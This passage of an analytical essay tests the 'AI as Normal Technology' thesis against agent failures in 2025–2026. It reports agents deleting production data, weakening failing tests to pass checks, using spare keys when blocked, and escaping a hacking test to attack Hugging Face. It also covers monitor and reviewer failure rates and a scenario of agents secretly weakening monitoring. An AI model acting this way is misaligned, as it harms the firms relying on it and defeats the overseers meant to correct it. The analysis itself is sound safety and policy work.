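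These numbers are evidence that safeguards are valuable, but they are little evidence about causes, because even a reckless agent's deletion counts as preventable if some layer of protection could have stopped it. The right barrier is also easier to specify after an incident than before it. The survey ends before the spring and summer of 2026, so it omits the incidents in which agents tried hardest to get past their limits.

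Few products meet the half of the proposal that requires evidence. Ng and colleagues examined the public documentation of 12 agent systems and found that 11 record the output of the agent's tools. Only two require something like proof before they accept the work, and one of those is a benchmark rather than a product.

The proposal relies on several layers, so that an error that passes one will meet another. Ng and colleagues state conditions under which separate checks combine into a single reliable one, including that the programs verifying different tasks are independent of one another. Real checks may not be independent. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and allowed 116. The testers had refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only six (5%) of the 116 that it allowed, so they were less likely to stop the commands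 that the classifier missed.

It is even harder to keep a check independent of an agent that is trying to pass it. In one of Ng and colleagues' examples, an agent repairs a bug, and the harness accepts the repair if the agent has changed some code and the developer's tests pass. The agent is allowed to write to certain test directories. If those contain the tests that the harness runs, an agent that can't fix the bug could weaken the failing test and still produce valid proof. Preventing the agent from changing those tests would solve that problem, but somebody has to think of doing so, which is more likely if they know that the agent tends to game tests.

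Before relying on a barrier, a firm can test for this behaviour by giving the agent a job in a realistic copy of the firm's system, blocking a step the job requires, and leaving a spare key in an unrelated file. If the agent reports the problem and stops, ordinary limits will probably hold. If it uses the key, the firm needs stronger limits or a different model. One run is not enough. Even if the agent left the key alone in 300 runs, it could still use the key about 1% of the time.

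## What the diagnosis means for AI as a normal technology

A firm needs time, money and a reason to expect trouble to test an agent 300 times with a spare key. Narayanan and Kapoor think most firms will find that reason, because an agent that nobody can control is bad for business and because companies and regulators have managed dangerous technologies before. How well the agent failures of 2025 and 2026 fit that view depends on what caused them.

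### What Narayanan and Kapoor predict

"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Researchers can invent new methods quickly, but companies then have to build products from them and reorganise their work. Electricity had little effect on productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around the production line.

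Safety concerns slow adoption further. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been relying on doctors who had spotted the sepsis first. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will hesitate to hand important decisions to systems that can fail like this, and that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads and the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and went out of business.

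"AI as Normal Technology" rejects two ways of controlling AI as general solutions. One is to train a model well and leave safety decisions to it. The other is to have a person approve every action, which it argues would probably turn into rubber-stamping. It favors methods between these extremes, such as audits, monitoring, narrow permissions, reversible actions and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set threshold. For governments it recommends resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does, for example through early warning systems and compulsory accident reporting.

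Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. Suppose a robot asked to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. They argue that its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with anything important. They also expect systems trained by reward to pursue a single objective over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended, real-world situations.

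### Their later work on agents

Narayanan returned to the subject in a talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). His team had measured agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, checking whether an agent succeeds consistently, copes with small changes in its surroundings, can tell whether it has done a task correctly, and fails in ways people can undo. Across models released over about two years, accuracy rose steeply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

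He concluded that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without supervision. He mentioned deleted production data as one of the problems that companies discovered after automating too hastily.

Narayanan gave this talk before the attack on Hugging Face became public. *At a glance* lists his and Kapoor's most important essays up to August 2026, and none of the titles refers to the attack. They may have discussed it elsewhere, but for now others have to work out what their argument implies about it.

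### If the cause is a lack of skill

The normal-technology thesis is strongest if agents fail mainly through error. Errors should become rarer as models improve, and until then firms have a financial reason to delay using agents.

A firm can correctly decide when to automate a job without knowing how the model works. Suppose automation would save $40,000 a year but carry a 10% yearly chance of a mistake costing $1 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so the firm should wait. If better models halve the risk each year, the expected loss falls to $50,000 after one year and $25,000 after two, when automation starts to pay.

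The firm will misjudge when to automate if other people bear part of the cost. If half of the $1 million would fall on its customers, the firm may count only $50,000 at first and $25,000 a year later, and automate a year too early. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this problem, which they say has led to races to the bottom in industries from meatpacking to steamboats. They propose regulation that makes companies pay for unsafe practices.

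The reliability results support the forecast of slow adoption but fit poorly with the competence diagnosis. If reliability improves much more slowly than accuracy, firms can't assume that the next model will no longer make the mistakes that worry them. The results also don't establish that these mistakes are errors of skill. A measure of whether damage can be undone gives a deleted database the same score if the agent misunderstood its command or if it disregarded a rule.

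Waiting also requires a firm to know which of its uses are risky. PocketOS gave its agent a routine job in staging, but a token in another file made the job high-stakes. A firm trying carefully to follow Narayanan's two-out-of-three rule could still break it without noticing.

### If the cause is missing safeguards

If the main problem is poor protection, the thesis predicts that institutions will learn. The Replit and PocketOS incidents are a small test of this. Replit announced separate development and production databases within two days of Lemkin's loss in July 2025. *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a list of incidents kept by the software vendor Oso, also credits Replit with backups and one-click restoration. Nine months later, an agent deleted PocketOS's live data, which was hosted by a different company.

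On a favourable reading, Replit and Railway both learned quickly from their own accidents. The accidents also exposed different gaps, a shared database at Replit and an overly powerful token at Railway. Nine months is a short time for a lesson to spread through an industry, especially if adaptation takes decades, as the normal-technology view holds.

The less favourable reading is that Railway didn't need to learn from Replit's accident, because engineers have long known that deletions should be reversible and Railway already delayed them on its own website. It extended the delay to its API only after Crane's loss became public, although another customer had lost a volume the same way eleven days before he did. Replit took almost eleven months to shut down its old shared databases and does not seem to have published the postmortem it promised.

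The two accidents suggest that a company fixes its own product quickly after a public embarrassment, but that other companies may not examine theirs until the same happens to them. Mandatory accident reporting, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, is meant to shorten that delay. The PocketOS accident is therefore a reason to favour this policy over relying on firms to learn unaided, although two cases are too few to establish how fast the industry learns.

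The policy needs a government to carry it out. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the same two authors published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, opposes emergency powers over what AI companies may release, partly because such powers tend to grow and partly because rivals can match the most advanced models within months. But the authors concede that the ordinary means of control they favor are weak. They call the American government's efforts at resilience "underwhelming" and say it has taken no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both sides of the debate support. They blame decades of accumulated vetoes and procedure.

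A company can also fail to learn from its own warning signs. OpenAI reports that by 4 July 2026, about a week before the attack on Hugging Face, its agents' activity had knocked out an internal server that distributes software packages. The next day its staff opened a security incident. They blocked a known way of gaining extra permissions, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the agents' message board. The agents built another board after the hacking tests resumed.

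OpenAI's staff responded sensibly to a security fault, but repairing the server dealt with only part of the cause. Many of the agents still had impossible tasks and were still inclined to look for a way round them.

### If the cause is the model's disposition

The normal-technology thesis is weakened most if models tend to continue despite clear warnings. PocketOS could choose a model, write rules for it and limit its access, but neither PocketOS nor Cursor, which built its product on Anthropic's model, could inspect the training that had shaped the model's behaviour. Even the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not check OpenAI's account of its training.

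This kind of dependence is common in normal industries. A hospital can't retest every drug it buys, so it relies on the manufacturer's trials and the regulator that checked them. Under a similar arrangement, ordinary institutions would still control AI, but attention would shift from the firms that use models to the few that train them. Narayanan and Kapoor generally want regulators to focus on use, with exceptions such as transparency requirements for developers. If dispositions cause much of the harm, those exceptions become a large part of the policy.

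The same diagnosis makes it harder to rely on many separate defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when many products use one model, they share its weaknesses, just as computers running Microsoft Windows shared the weaknesses that worms exploited. A tendency to look for other credentials when blocked is one such weakness. Thousands of firms could configure their systems differently and still have agents that react to a blocked step in the same way.

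Market pressure may not correct the tendency either. Anthropic released the version of Mythos 5 that its employees found more usable, and later concluded that this was a mistake. Users notice immediately when an agent keeps stopping to ask questions, but may go years without meeting the rare case in which it should have asked. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a crash damages a carmaker's reputation because people can see what went wrong, while social media companies face less pressure because researchers still dispute what harm their products do. A deleted database is as visible as a crash, but customers will find it much harder to identify the disposition that contributed to it, particularly when the vendor can point to a bad password setting.

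Greater skill could then make failures worse. Scientific American quotes Joshua Saxe, a security specialist formerly at Meta, as saying that OpenAI's test was "totally normal" and that the industry had run similar ones for years. In his view, the models had become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems. The same bad habit in a weaker model would have produced some failed login attempts. Better models may also become more cautious, as some of Anthropic's newer ones did in simulation, but that depends on how a developer trains them, not on skill alone.

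Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that single-minded agents would be ineffective is hard to reconcile with the ExploitGym agents, which were working towards one score and were effective enough to break into an outside company. A defender of the forecast could object that a hacking test with one flag to find is much narrower than the open-ended situations it was meant to cover. The PocketOS deletion is closer to those situations, but the public record of it has too little detail to settle the question.

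### When no person stands in between

How much a model's disposition matters depends on how its output is checked before it takes effect. A user who gets bad advice from a chatbot may reconsider before acting on it, but an agent's decision goes straight to the harness.

Suppose a model proposes 10,000 actions and 200 are harmful. A reviewer who catches 95% of the harmful ones lets 10 through. Retraining that halves the number of harmful proposals would prevent 5 harmful actions with this reviewer in place, and 100 with no reviewer. The model's habits therefore matter twenty times as much when no one reviews its actions.

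Those figures assume an alert reviewer, but the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. With reviewers like them, retraining would prevent about 86 harmful actions, nearly as many as it would with no reviewer. A person who approves commands automatically does little to protect a firm from a reckless model.

This also means Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety isn't a property of the model applies only partly to agents. When an agent both chooses the target and carries out the action, its readiness to check is one of the safeguards, and sometimes the last one.

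Monitoring and circuit breakers can replace some of what the person used to do. They work best when a dangerous action is easy to define in advance, such as deleting a whole database. It is much harder to write a threshold for an agent that uses a valid key for a purpose its owner never considered.

### The attack as a warning shot

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, calls it a major warning shot, speaking for herself rather than for METR. She is struck by how quickly things changed. Six months earlier, a typical known case of cheating involved one agent editing a test or opening an answer file, whereas the July attack grew out of cooperation among hundreds of agents.

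Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company by early 2027. If the company kept handing its research to agents, the hidden group could weaken the monitoring and influence the training of later models. She regards the July attack as more than halfway from ordinary cheating to a takeover. Nobody has a way to measure that distance, and her forecast assumes another jump in both the agents' abilities and their ambitions. The July agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, which concerns Cotra because it leaves open how well they could have fooled people had they tried.

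Axios also describes the attack as a warning shot, and reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test environment. In the normal technology thesis, Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can examine a model's internals and use AI to detect deceptive behaviour. However, the AI that read transcripts for the Hugging Face investigators was not very reliable, and although such tools may improve, the agents may too.

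A deeper disagreement is about where the danger arises. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks come mainly from deployment, which organisations can slow down. Cotra's scenario takes place inside the company that develops the model, before customers have adopted anything. The May essay concedes a related point, that criminals can misuse AI without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. An agent that escapes from a test also bypasses that process. Hugging Face was harmed when agents it had not chosen to deploy attacked it.

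Other critics object to the thesis more broadly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and calls for urgent technical progress on alignment. People's hopes don't make the thesis false, but the call for alignment progress matters if dispositions are the cause, because Narayanan and Kapoor argue that control requires no technical breakthrough. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column whose writer is engaged to an Anthropic employee, complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

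### Agents as genies

In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) compare agents to the creatures in old stories that grant wishes exactly as worded. King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and lost his food and his daughter. They write that older software tends to fail by crashing or freezing, while agents increasingly fail by continuing to act. They propose measuring a "genie coefficient", the difference between what an agent does and what the person meant.

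The genie comparison fits the agent that made room for its user in a full gym class, since nobody had told it to leave other people's places alone. It fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because a genie follows instructions literally and misses their meaning, while the ExploitGym agents broke an explicit rule in pursuit of a score. The genie coefficient could still measure how far they strayed, but choosing a remedy would also require knowing whether they had understood the rule.

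Raghavan and Schneier are closer to the normal-technology view than their title suggests. They write that laws, unions, standards and courts eventually shaped earlier technologies, usually after significant preventable damage. Narayanan and Kapoor give much the same history. The remaining dispute is over how much damage AI will do before institutions shape it, and agents that act quickly and without supervision could increase that damage.

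### Replies from the normal-technology side

Defenders of the thesis can point out that the agents in these incidents kept to their assigned tasks and showed no separate ambition to gain power. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that OpenAI's model was in some sense doing what it was told, but still regards it as a misaligned AI going rogue. He assumed that the instructions didn't forbid hacking other companies, but they did limit the permitted methods. The agents broke those rules in pursuing their goal, which makes the defence weaker than he allowed.

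The reply still has some merit. If an agent misbehaves to finish a task, its managers can assign tasks it can complete and allow it to stop. Anthropic's internal research model readily gave up in many reruns once its instructions let it do so without penalty. This ordinary management worked better than one would expect against a system determined to escape.

The thesis's other main defence is that the worst cases arose in laboratory tests, without the protections of a commercial product. OpenAI's harness and standing instructions reduced similar behaviour by as much as a hundredfold. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented the attack. She adds that talk of autonomy or intent benefits OpenAI by excusing the company and making its models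 look powerful.

Khlaaf is right that a story about rebellious machines can hide a badly built test. But blaming the agents' disposition doesn't excuse OpenAI, which was responsible for both their training and the network they escaped through.

The laboratory setting also complicates the story of the paperclip robot, in which Narayanan and Kapoor expect a badly behaved system to fail early tests and go back for redesign. OpenAI did deactivate the main model in the attack, as they would predict. But their argument assumes that failing an early test does little harm to outsiders, and this failure reached another company's systems. Lumenova AI's *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (2026), a vendor's article, claims that testing before deployment caught none of the four incidents it describes, including the PocketOS deletion. This claim doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack well, because the attack happened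 during such a test. It is fair for PocketOS, since Crane's agent ran on a model that had already passed its developer's tests and gone on sale.
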